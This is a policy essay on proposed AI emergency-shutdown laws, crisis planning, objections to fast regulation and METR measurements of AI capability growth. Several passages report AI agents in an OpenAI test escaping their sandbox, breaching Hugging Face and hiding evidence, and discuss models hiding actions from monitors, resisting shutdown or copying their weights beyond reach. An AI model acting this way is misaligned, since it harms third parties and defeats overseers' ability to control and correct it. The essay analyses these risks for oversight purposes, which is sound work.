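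The AI Kill Switch Act has nearly the opposite problem. Some of the incidents it covers require no harm, such as a model hiding its actions from a monitoring system or interfering with a shutdown instruction. For incidents defined by harm, 10 deaths or $100 million in damage is enough. But the Secretary can act only after an incident has occurred. A law could combine the two approaches, allowing a limited order after a harmless loss of control and a full shutdown when mass harm looks likely.

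#### Models still inside the company

The bill by Lieu and Moran excludes incidents that happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning tests in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. This is sensible, since companies shouldn't be punished for finding faults in their own laboratories. But the exclusion might also cover the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they were taking a cybersecurity test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so Commerce or Homeland Security could argue that the test was no longer controlled once the agents got out. It would be better to settle this in the bill than in court during an emergency.

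The revenue test creates another gap. The bill covers companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year and that offer it to others. Read literally, the bill could leave out a model that a company has never sold, or one it launched earlier in the current year. Homeland Security would have 90 days to update the definitions by rule, so officials could fix this if they noticed it. NC12 also focuses on AI systems available to the public or to essential services.

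Only the FRONTIER Act clearly covers development and internal use. That coverage matters for an intelligence explosion because a company could use a new model to do its research for months before releasing anything. But none of the three drafts has a trigger for recursive self-improvement, so even a company whose models did all of its research would not trigger any of them until officials could show a more specific danger.

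#### When the powers would start

The emergency section of the FRONTIER Act does not require the Secretary to write rules first, and the Secretary can appoint the new Under Secretary without a Senate vote. The monitoring would take longer to set up. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to create the channel for incident reports and, through a separate rule-making, to begin licensing independent verifiers. Once the first suitable verifier is licensed, the largest developers would have a year to hire one.

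Under the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026), a verifier that judges a model to be an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. But under the bill's timetable, these verifiers might not be in place until about eighteen months after enactment. If Hinton is right about the year, the Secretary would have the power in time but little outside help in using it.

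NC12 would take effect more slowly, because it only allows ministers to create the powers through later regulations. But it does more than the American bills to ensure that an order would work. Data centre operators would have to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line to the government and hold regular emergency exercises. They could not restart after a shutdown until they had investigated the cause and taken steps to prevent a recurrence.

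### Planning for a crisis

A government might need more than a shutdown power. In 2024 Akash Wasil and three co-authors examined whether the federal government could detect and respond to AI-related threats to national security. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published work on AI security incidents in September 2025, and the RAND Corporation outlined a plan for a loss of control over AI the following month. Mengesha and colleagues wanted a single method for many kinds of crisis.

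Supporters of this view start from the claim that governments are bad at predicting which crisis will come. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not account for the spread of Covid-19 by people without symptoms. Britain's security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. A legislator who relied on it could miss a disputed AI risk.

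The alternative is capability-based planning, which defence and homeland security departments have used for decades. Planners collect a wide range of scenarios, ask what the government would need to do in each, and invest first in abilities that help in many of them. They can do this without agreeing on how likely any scenario is.

For AI, the team chose four classes of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. They varied the scenarios in each class along three yes-or-no dimensions, for up to eight combinations per class. For loss of control, one dimension was whether recursive self-improvement had taken place. They did this to avoid a mistake in an earlier American exercise, in which 12 of 15 national planning scenarios concerned terrorism and skewed the resulting list of abilities.

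They then described each ability as an action on a target, such as containing a model or cutting off its computing power. Raters asked whether each ability was relevant to a scenario, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They then scored how much it would help and how much harm it might do to others.

The pilot covered only 13 of 65 abilities. The researchers assigned the ratings themselves, with at most two raters for each ability, so the results are suggestive at best. All but one of the 13 generally had to be prepared in advance. Existing institutions could handle parts of a biological or cyber crisis but were much less ready for a loss of control. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 abilities at once, with no substitutes. If a larger panel of experts confirmed this, a government that had only passed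 a shutdown law might have gained very little.

The most widely useful abilities were getting institutions to act together and organising a joint international response. Both ranked near the top under most of the strategies the team tried, whether a government wanted to avoid regrets or insure against the worst case. A government could act on this with few resources by naming a lead agency for each type of crisis and checking whether officials already have working relationships with the developers, cloud companies and allied regulators they would have to call. Most of this would not require Congress to pass a law. But the method does not determine when to act, so someone would still have to write the triggers.

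Chan and colleagues also want governments to prepare, because an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking. To help institutions respond faster, they suggest emergency plans for situations such as a loss of control over AI, a geopolitical crisis or a severe shock to employment. They also suggest finding safe ways to use AI in government work, so that officials can keep pace with others who use it.

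The paper's most specific idea for an emergency is to arrange with data centre operators and AI companies how to pause particular AI research workloads. This would be much narrower than closing a data centre, which might also run hospital records or payment systems. The paper also recommends war games. People inside the industry back the list of measures, but the paper asks policymakers to "consider" most of them and does not draft the law that would put them into effect.

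### What could go wrong

A trigger works only if someone notices that it has been reached. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting period starts when a developer has enough information to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company that looks less carefully may have less to report. Companies could also redesign a system to stay just below a threshold, and AI systems may hide the evidence, as the agents in the Hugging Face breach tried to do.

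Supporters can reply that the government would have several sources of information. The bill would let members of the public report incidents confidentially, and the verifiers would have access to a developer's records and staff. Several triggers are also harder to avoid than one. These measures should catch many ordinary attempts at evasion, but they offer less protection against a model that hides its abilities from everyone.

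Officials may hesitate even after a trigger is met. Under all three drafts, the minister or secretary "may" act but is not required to. Switching off a popular model would cost a company a great deal of money and annoy millions of users within minutes, while the harm it prevented might never become visible. An American secretary also serves the president, and Congress would not replace the president's judgement with its own by passing an emergency power. President Trump has dismissed the warnings as a hoax.

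An official would be less likely to hesitate if smaller steps were available. The AI Kill Switch Act calls for Homeland Security to consider a graduated system in which companies could slow a model down, disable one ability or move users to an older version before shutting anything off. Congress could also let a limited restriction take effect when a trigger is met, unless the official publishes reasons for blocking it. That would limit delay, but a badly written trigger would automatically impose harmful restrictions.

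The opposite worry is that officials will act too readily or for the wrong reasons. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use poorly designed powers to slow every company except one it favours. Six weeks is a long time in this industry, and under the FRONTIER Act no court could review a provisional order until a final order was issued, except on constitutional grounds. A secretary could seriously harm a favoured company's rival with a provisional order and then let it lapse.

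The bill has several protections against this. The Secretary must inform Congress within three days, publish final orders with any necessary redactions, and show at a hearing that adequate evidence supports the order. A second provisional order requires materially different facts. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It could therefore leave the executive with less freedom than it has now, even though it creates an emergency power. People who fear a slow response may dislike that clause, because it would prevent the executive from improvising if the procedure failed.

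The United States has already restricted access to a model without any such law. According to Westminster Brief, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, cited the US government's decision to withdraw foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 when she warned MPs about relying on foreign technology. An American shutdown order could likewise cut off hospitals or businesses abroad that had no say in it.

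The hardest objection to answer is that a shutdown order may arrive after the model has been copied. If the weights fill two terabytes, a ten-gigabit connection can copy them in under half an hour, while the prepared response in the example above took 80 hours. The FRONTIER Act's orders extend to modified versions and to new models trained largely on the original's outputs. But they bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. They may not cover a cloud company that has unknowingly rented servers to a runaway model, and a foreign thief will ignore them. If the developer has published the weights, an order cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded.

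A copy still needs chips to run on, and the largest models need a lot of them, so cloud companies could find and close many of the accounts involved if someone had arranged this with them beforehand. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, the only additional abilities that existential scenarios required, compared with lesser catastrophes, were ways to contain computing power, models, their deployment and the surrounding infrastructure. Governments would do better still to have some triggers take effect earlier, when testing shows that a model can copy itself but the developer still holds the only copy.

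## The view that fast law on extinction warnings would do more harm than good

People oppose fast legislation on extinction warnings for different reasons, which they often conflate. Some think the danger is remote or imaginary. Others think it may be real but expect a hurried law to be a bad one, to give China the lead in AI, or to draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. Someone can hold any one of these views without the others, so refuting one does not refute the rest.

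The reasons also affect different parts of the inequality p × d × L > C, which compares the expected benefit of acting now with its downsides. If the danger is remote, p is small. If it would arrive slowly, d, the gain from acting early, is small. A badly drafted law lowers d and raises C, and distraction from present harms also raises C. If restraint lets a more reckless rival take the lead, d could be negative, meaning that the law would make a catastrophe more likely.

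### The danger is remote, or of another kind

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, give the most developed version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to change the world a great deal, but over decades. They think people can keep control of it without drastic laws.

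They separate several steps that happen at different speeds. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, people start to use the products, and firms slowly reorganise their work around them. A sudden advance in methods speeds up only the first step. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners did not gain much from it until they redesigned their factories around production lines.

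The process is even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. DeepMind's AlphaZero program learned chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars have improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but it took more than two decades because developers couldn't let them learn by crashing. The software company Epic made a tool for predicting sepsis that took into account whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. It looked accurate in testing but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

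If AI's harms spread only as fast as people adopt it, officials will see them coming for years and can regulate each one as it appears. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically. Circuit breakers are also a good example of a trigger, although regulators added these after the crash.

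The essay compares preparing for superintelligence today with trying to predict computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. A legal scholar who reviewed it in Jotwell takes this to mean that any preparation made now would be mistargeted. The scholar adds that the argument applies only to aggressive safety laws, and leaves room for laws on deepfakes, misinformation and lost jobs.

The argument is weakest for harms that can occur before AI is widely adopted. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded this about misuse in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. An attacker can use a model to break into a hospital's computers without first reorganising a company. Their essay replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had accepted their account of jobs but not their account of risk, and had asked whether AI is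 normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026).

The Hugging Face breach was an even harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor, because the agents were still taking a test inside OpenAI, and the 2025 essay had said that AI's risks come mainly from deployment. On 14 September, two days before Hinton's briefing, they published *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* in AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hacking. The concession about development matters most for Congress, since an intelligence explosion would happen inside the AI companies, before any of the slow steps begin.

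Narayanan and Kapoor still think the incidents broadly fit their view. The agents' behaviour was discovered while they were far from able to do serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reacted fiercely. They say that whether this reaction changes the companies' behaviour is a test of their framework. An August 2026 essay in their list, *At a glance*, concludes from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research, but two case studies are little evidence of how long that will remain true.

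Narayanan and Kapoor, the best-known sceptics of a fast AI takeover, have moved some way towards the recommendations of people who worry about existential risk. They consider new policy urgent, though not a ban. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, standards for how companies manage safety, and more investment in AI control. AI control means limiting a model from outside, for example by cutting off its network access, instead of relying on training to make it behave. Narayanan and Kapoor say known control methods would have prevented the breach but that more capable agents will need better ones.

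Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and used to be Meta's chief AI scientist, has a different reason for doubt. He thinks large language models are essentially a dead end on the way to human-level AI. In a talk reported by Brown University (2026), he said that AI needs a "world model", which predicts the results of an action and so can be used for planning. He also told *Fortune* that he had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents, saying that the agents were doing what people had asked and that their sandboxes (sealed test environments) were "leaky and horribly designed" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). His new company, AMI Labs, works on world models, so he has a commercial interest in the claim that AI needs them, just as OpenAI's leaders have one in the opposite claim.

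Even if LeCun is right about language models, his argument gives legislators limited reassurance. A system can do a lot of damage without matching people at everything, and the argument would no longer hold once LeCun or anyone else built a good world model.

Bengio said after the breach that controlled tests had for months shown agents willing to cheat and deceive, according to The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*. He expects more such cases if AI development continues on its current path. A leaky sandbox explains how the agents got out, but not why they then attacked another company. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but argues that this is the wrong question because AI might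 change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

A serious harm with no smaller ones before it would count heavily against Narayanan and Kapoor's view, as would agents that took over computers and kept control of them despite competent security. LeCun would have to reconsider if a language model could plan reliably in physical situations unlike any in its training.

### Laws made in haste are bad laws

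People can believe AI is dangerous and still fear the law a frightened Congress would write. Eight days after OpenAI's disclosure, the law professor Kate Klonick (2026) wrote in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that self-serving hype about the breach was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. She considered this a more important lesson than the idea that AI had gone rogue.

Narayanan and Kapoor judge how much justification a measure needs by how "extraordinary" it is. A measure is more extraordinary if it restricts people before any harm has occurred, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would clearly restrict developers before a catastrophe, even if only other people would misuse their models. But it would not bypass the normal process, because Congress would have to pass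 it. The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act is harder to classify, because Congress would authorise it in the ordinary way but one official could then stop a model before any hearing.

Earlier attempts to restrict digital technology show what can go wrong. In the 1990s, the US federal government feared that encryption would help criminals hide their messages, so it limited exports of encryption software, proposed built-in access for the police and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action later undid most of these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

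A slow process can also improve a bad draft. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first version would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. That version might also have outlawed sharing a good deal of ordinary information about chemistry. The version that Congress eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

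A false alarm can cost a government credibility as well as money, as the American swine flu vaccination programme of 1976 did.

Events have already made one provision of the European Union's AI Act out of date. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which the Act defines mainly by their results, such as a death, serious damage to property or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An agent that escapes from a test and breaks into another company's computers does not clearly fit that definition. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the Hugging Face breach exposed key limitations in the reporting duty. It recommends that regulators interpret the rules according to their purpose, so that similar incidents are reported. It also cites a May 2026 incident involving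 RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

But the EU spent more than three years on the Act, so haste does not explain the problem. Detailed rules about a fast-changing technology can become outdated however long legislators take to write them. Sanders and Casar's bill is a better example of haste, since they had to rewrite its definition of superintelligence within three weeks.

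Critics also worry that AI laws protect large companies. If compliance takes ten lawyers, OpenAI can easily hire them, but a start-up may have to close. *AI #179 Part 2*, a newsletter issue on the FRONTIER Act, points out that the full licensing scheme applies only to companies with very large revenues and AI spending. Some supporters of open models, whose weights anyone can download, still oppose the bill because a regulator could change the thresholds. The newsletter replies that no bill can both deal with catastrophic risks and guarantee that anyone may publish any open model.

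A bad statute is much harder to repeal than a bad executive order. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI safety in October 2023, and Trump rescinded it less than fifteen months later. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the tasks in Trump's own AI order of June 2026 resemble those in the order he rescinded. The FRONTIER Act would be much harder to undo. The newsletter objects that the bill would permanently override state laws, so nobody else could step in if the federal official in charge had no interest in enforcement.

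Supporters of early action reply that waiting often leads to hasty lawmaking right after a disaster. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments need years to build the capacity to govern transformative AI, so they cannot wait until it exists. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They want the government to help schools, hospitals and power grids find weaknesses in their computer systems, and to screen orders for synthetic DNA more carefully. They warn that policymakers who neglect this work may later have to adopt more burdensome and less effective measures. They also admit that federal action on resilience has been underwhelming so far.

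This reply works best for laws that build staff and expertise, which the government can redirect if the danger turns out to be different. It does less to justify a permanent ban. Congress could reduce the risk of error by making more provisions expire unless it renews them, although an expiry date gives opponents a chance to end a law that works.

The argument against passing laws quickly would look weaker if Congress passed an AI law within a few months and regulators could apply it for years without major changes. It would also look weaker if a comparison of past technology laws showed that legislators had to correct those passed slowly as often as those passed quickly.

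### Restraint at home hands the lead to rivals

The White House makes the competition argument in Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) attributes the American lead in AI to the industry's talent and to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". AP reports that Trump also sees the industry as an engine of the American stock market.

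Under the order's voluntary system, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give federal officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. The White House also wants officials and developers to choose those partners together, so that early access helps strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

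Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* quotes a clause under which the order does not create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This clause prevents agencies from reading a licensing power into the order, but Congress could still create one by statute.

A more specific version of the argument comes from computer security. *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, argues that people who defend computer networks need the best AI available, and that they may switch to Chinese models if the government hobbles American ones. It therefore calls on Washington to make clear that it will not ban models with sophisticated cyber abilities. The post accepts that regulation could have a point in principle, but says it would have to be global, which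 feels impossible at present.

How much a law would damage the American lead depends heavily on what it requires. A duty to report incidents would mostly take up the time of lawyers and security staff. A compulsory 30-day review might delay a release by a month, but the White House already invites companies to give officials up to 30 days of early access, so it evidently does not think a delay of that length would destroy the lead. A compulsory review could still be worse for companies than the voluntary one if officials were allowed to miss the deadline. An indefinite halt to training would damage the lead far more than a reporting duty or a review. Politicians who cite China as a reason to reject every AI law tend to ignore these differences.

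Narayanan and Kapoor think rivals, especially foreign governments, can match the most advanced American capabilities within months. A pause could easily erase a lead that short, but such a lead is also less valuable, because any advantage an American company gains by moving fast would soon disappear.

Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, also believes that no country wins a race to an uncontrollable system. In The Indian Express' *‘We need to slow down’* (2026), he distinguishes such systems from controllable "tool" AI, which helps people with tasks such as research. A country could then develop tools quickly while holding back on autonomy. But companies often sell one model for both purposes, and a customer can turn a research assistant into an agent by connecting it to other software.

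Critics also doubt that governments could enforce a pause without intrusive monitoring. At a DealBook panel in November, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in frontier training. Max Hodak, a brain-implant entrepreneur, objected that a training ban would require "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). This is probably an exaggeration while the largest models need big data centres, but the objection would be much stronger if someone found a way to train dangerous models on a few hundred chips.

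If regulation erodes the American lead, the gap between the best American and Chinese models should narrow faster after binding rules take effect than before. California's disclosure law allows a first test, but its requirements are mild, so an unchanged gap would be weak evidence about the effects of a licensing law. The argument also assumes that rivals would keep advancing their AI. It would be weaker if China restrained its own developers, especially without an American promise to do the same.

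### Talk of extinction draws attention from present harms

AI systems can already discriminate, spread false information and put people out of work. Some critics fear that legislators will neglect these problems if they spend their time on extinction. An opinion piece in Undark suggests that the people who build and profit from AI are leading the call to worry about its existential risk partly because drawing attention to a hypothetical threat requires much less sacrifice from them than fixing present harms.

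Since the Hugging Face breach, critics have also objected to language that blames AI agents. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures many other issues. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, argued in a post quoted by The Indian Express that calling an agent reckless shifts responsibility away from the company that built it and failed to contain it. If the agent is to blame, the obvious remedy is more research on how to make agents behave, but if the company is to blame, governments can require tests before deployment, demand incident reports and make the company pay for foreseeable harm.

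Legislators may not have to choose between Dignum's remedies and those that many people who fear extinction want, because the two overlap a good deal. The FRONTIER Act already includes incident reports and outside checks, and someone who worries mainly about corporate negligence could support much of that bill without believing that AI might take over.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of extinction distracts the public from AI's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three online survey experiments, with 10,800 participants in total from the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The researchers then compared how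 much each group worried about different risks.

Contrary to the distraction argument, catastrophic headlines made participants more concerned about catastrophe without reducing their concern about present harms. Overall, participants were much more worried about immediate risks than existential ones. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes concluded that discussing long-term risks does not automatically take attention away from present problems. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further and argues that concern about one AI risk usually adds to concern about others.

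The experiments are good evidence about the immediate effect of headlines on ordinary people, but they provide little evidence about legislators. Participants could worry about two things at once because they did not have to divide limited time or money between them, whereas a committee that spends a morning on superintelligence cannot spend the same morning on discrimination. Headlines are also a much weaker influence than months of news coverage and private briefings from famous scientists. A better test for Congress would be to brief legislative aides on either extinction or present harms, then ask them to divide ten hearings among several AI problems.

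Congress's record so far gives the distraction argument little support. In late September 2026, when warnings of extinction were widely reported, the AI measure with the best chance of passing before the elections concerned electricity bills. The legislative framework that the White House sent to Congress in March also focused on present concerns, including child protection, intellectual property and censorship, according to AP. This evidence is weak, because nobody knows what other legislation members might have written if they had heard less about superintelligence.

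Extinction warnings could do harm even if they distract nobody. LeCun says they are damaging teenagers' mental health, according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). That is a reason to be careful about how people deliver such warnings in public, but it is a weaker objection to briefing senators in private.

Researchers could check the distraction argument against the committees' own schedules. The argument would be much weaker if hearings and bills on present harms stayed level or increased while those on catastrophic risk multiplied. Evidence that committee chairs had cancelled work on discrimination or privacy to make room for superintelligence would support the critics, and the Zurich experiments could not refute it.

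## How much warning a fast jump in AI capability would give

People who want Congress to act before there is proof and people who would rather wait disagree largely about how much warning there will be. That depends on how fast AI capabilities are rising and how soon officials hear about it.

### How fast capabilities are rising

The most widely quoted measure is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent, where length means the time a skilled human needs. METR gives each model more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them to learn how long they take. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR fits an S-shaped curve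 that predicts a model's chance of success from a task's length, then finds the length at which that chance is 50 per cent.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a human expert, not how long the model works on them. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The model also doesn't have an even chance at every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

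Horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019, doubling about every seven months up to 2025. METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks in January, and on that set horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March, so the 89-day figure needs some caution. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of about four months.

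Even people who study AI closely have underestimated how fast it has recently improved. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who later spoke at Hinton's briefing, forecast that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The leading model at the time managed about five hours. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. By March, Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

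She didn't treat the 12-hour figure as exact, because the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks that long, and for many of them it had to guess how long a person would need. In May it added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

METR's newest results, from 20 November, address part of this problem by including much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

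*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty about how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The horizons themselves were much less stable, and a consistent error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The claim that horizons double every few months is therefore more reliable than the claim that a particular model has reached 16 hours.

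*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that increasing a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This is because tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Some of the earlier growth in time horizons therefore took less improvement than it seemed to. This applies less to the latest gains, because the leading models had passed the 30-minute mark before 2026.

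### From 16 hours to 160

Sixteen hours is two working days, and 160 hours is about a month of full-time work. Going from one to the other is a tenfold increase, or about 3.3 doublings. That would take about 10 months if each doubling takes 89 days, 13 months if each takes four months, and 23 months if each takes seven.

METR added its first model with a horizon of about 16 hours to the chart on 8 May 2026. Counting from that day, the month-long horizon would arrive around the end of February 2027, in June 2027 or in April 2028, depending on the doubling time used. The first two dates fall before Hinton's year ends in September 2027, and the third falls well after. All three assume that the doubling time stays the same.

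An intelligence explosion would shorten it. Suppose the first doubling takes *a* months and each later one takes *f* times as long as the one before. Then *n* doublings take

a × (1 − f^n) / (1 − f)

months. If the first takes four months and *f* is 0.8, the first three take 4 + 3.2 + 2.56, or 9.8 months. The whole series, however many doublings it contains, ends at 4 / (1 − 0.8), or 20 months. No real horizon becomes infinite in month 20, so something would have to slow the process before then, but the sum shows how little time the later doublings need.

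The factor could also be above 1, in which case each doubling takes longer than the last and the series never ends. Every row of the table starts with a four-month doubling.

| Each doubling, compared with the last | First three doublings | First ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 times as long | 9.8 months | 17.9 months |
| The same length | 12 months | 40 months |
| 1.2 times as long | 14.6 months | 104 months |

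Ten doublings from 16 hours would give a horizon of about eight working years. Depending on *f*, that would take from a year and a half to almost nine years. But the three cases would look much alike at first. After 9.8 months, the horizon would be 128 hours in the accelerating case and about 87 hours in the steady one. Officials could not tell these two apart from a single measurement as imprecise as METR's for Opus 4.6, where the top of the interval was 12 times the bottom. They would need several good measurements in a row, and much of the warning time would be gone before they had them.

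Whether *f* is above or below 1 depends on what slows AI research down, and Chan and colleagues discuss several possible limits. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, and if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, software improvements alone could not produce an explosion. It is unclear whether they do, because researchers can sometimes predict the behaviour of a large model from very small ones. Some large training runs take three months or more, and adding researchers would not directly shorten them, although companies can keep improving a model after its main training. The supply of text on the internet is also growing too slowly to support even the current pace beyond 2028. Developers have partly got round this in mathematics and coding, where a model can generate its own attempts and learn from those that work.

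### Why a long horizon is not the same as danger

A model's time horizon indicates how difficult a task it can complete. The damage it could cause also depends on what it has access to, how well its developer contains it, and whether it tends to break rules. A model with a very long horizon might do no harm in a sealed laboratory. One with a modest horizon can be dangerous when it has an internet connection, as the Hugging Face breach suggests, because breaking into a badly protected server might take an expert an hour.

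METR's tasks are also cleaner than most work. They have clear instructions and need no background knowledge of a project, and a computer can score most of them. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, which may be much less than an experienced colleague could do.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026 edition) estimates how often agents complete real research tasks at the company without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents were therefore still failing at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October, months after METR had put the leading model's time horizon at about 16 hours.

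In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses such data to argue that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it badly overstate what AI can do in practice. Counting only tasks that agents complete 80 per cent of the time, he finds that the horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than those forecasts imply. He therefore thinks the case for imminent superintelligence rests on the wrong data.

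Naam is persuasive about the level, but the evidence on the pace is less one-sided. OpenAI's agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour ones in March. Unless the mix of tasks changed, the length of task they could do at that modest success rate more than doubled in seven months. Progress on real research may be several years behind the benchmarks and still be fast. It is also uneven, since agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

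### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's AI research "led" by Claude rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Claude leads work when it completes it by itself with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress at that stage. This is compatible with the rise in Claude's share, because even if Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the other 74 per cent at their old speed, the company would move only 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast.

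More recent evidence suggests a bigger effect. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their central measure, an index that combines many benchmarks, was growing 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were closer to 1.3 or to 3.

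Companies can also speed up by buying more chips, so the cause of a speed-up matters as much as its size. METR was confident that a faster build-up of training compute did not explain the change. It attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but stressed that this share is very uncertain. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI helped them mainly as an assistant and had not yet made many fully independent contributions. That assistance explains how the whole company can speed up by more than the 26 per cent figure alone would allow.

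The result may exaggerate general progress because the index relies on tasks that are easy to check. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the speed-up falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from every developer. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff guessed that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought, and because saving one person time may only move the delay to the next stage of a project.

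METR also saw no major limit on algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it said it was not confident in this conclusion and had changed its mind about the possible limits several times during the assessment. Still, the doubling that Anthropic had not found by the summer had plausibly happened by October.

### What models of an intelligence explosion predict

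An intelligence explosion requires each gain to make the next one come sooner, so a company that becomes twice as fast and then stays at that speed would not qualify.

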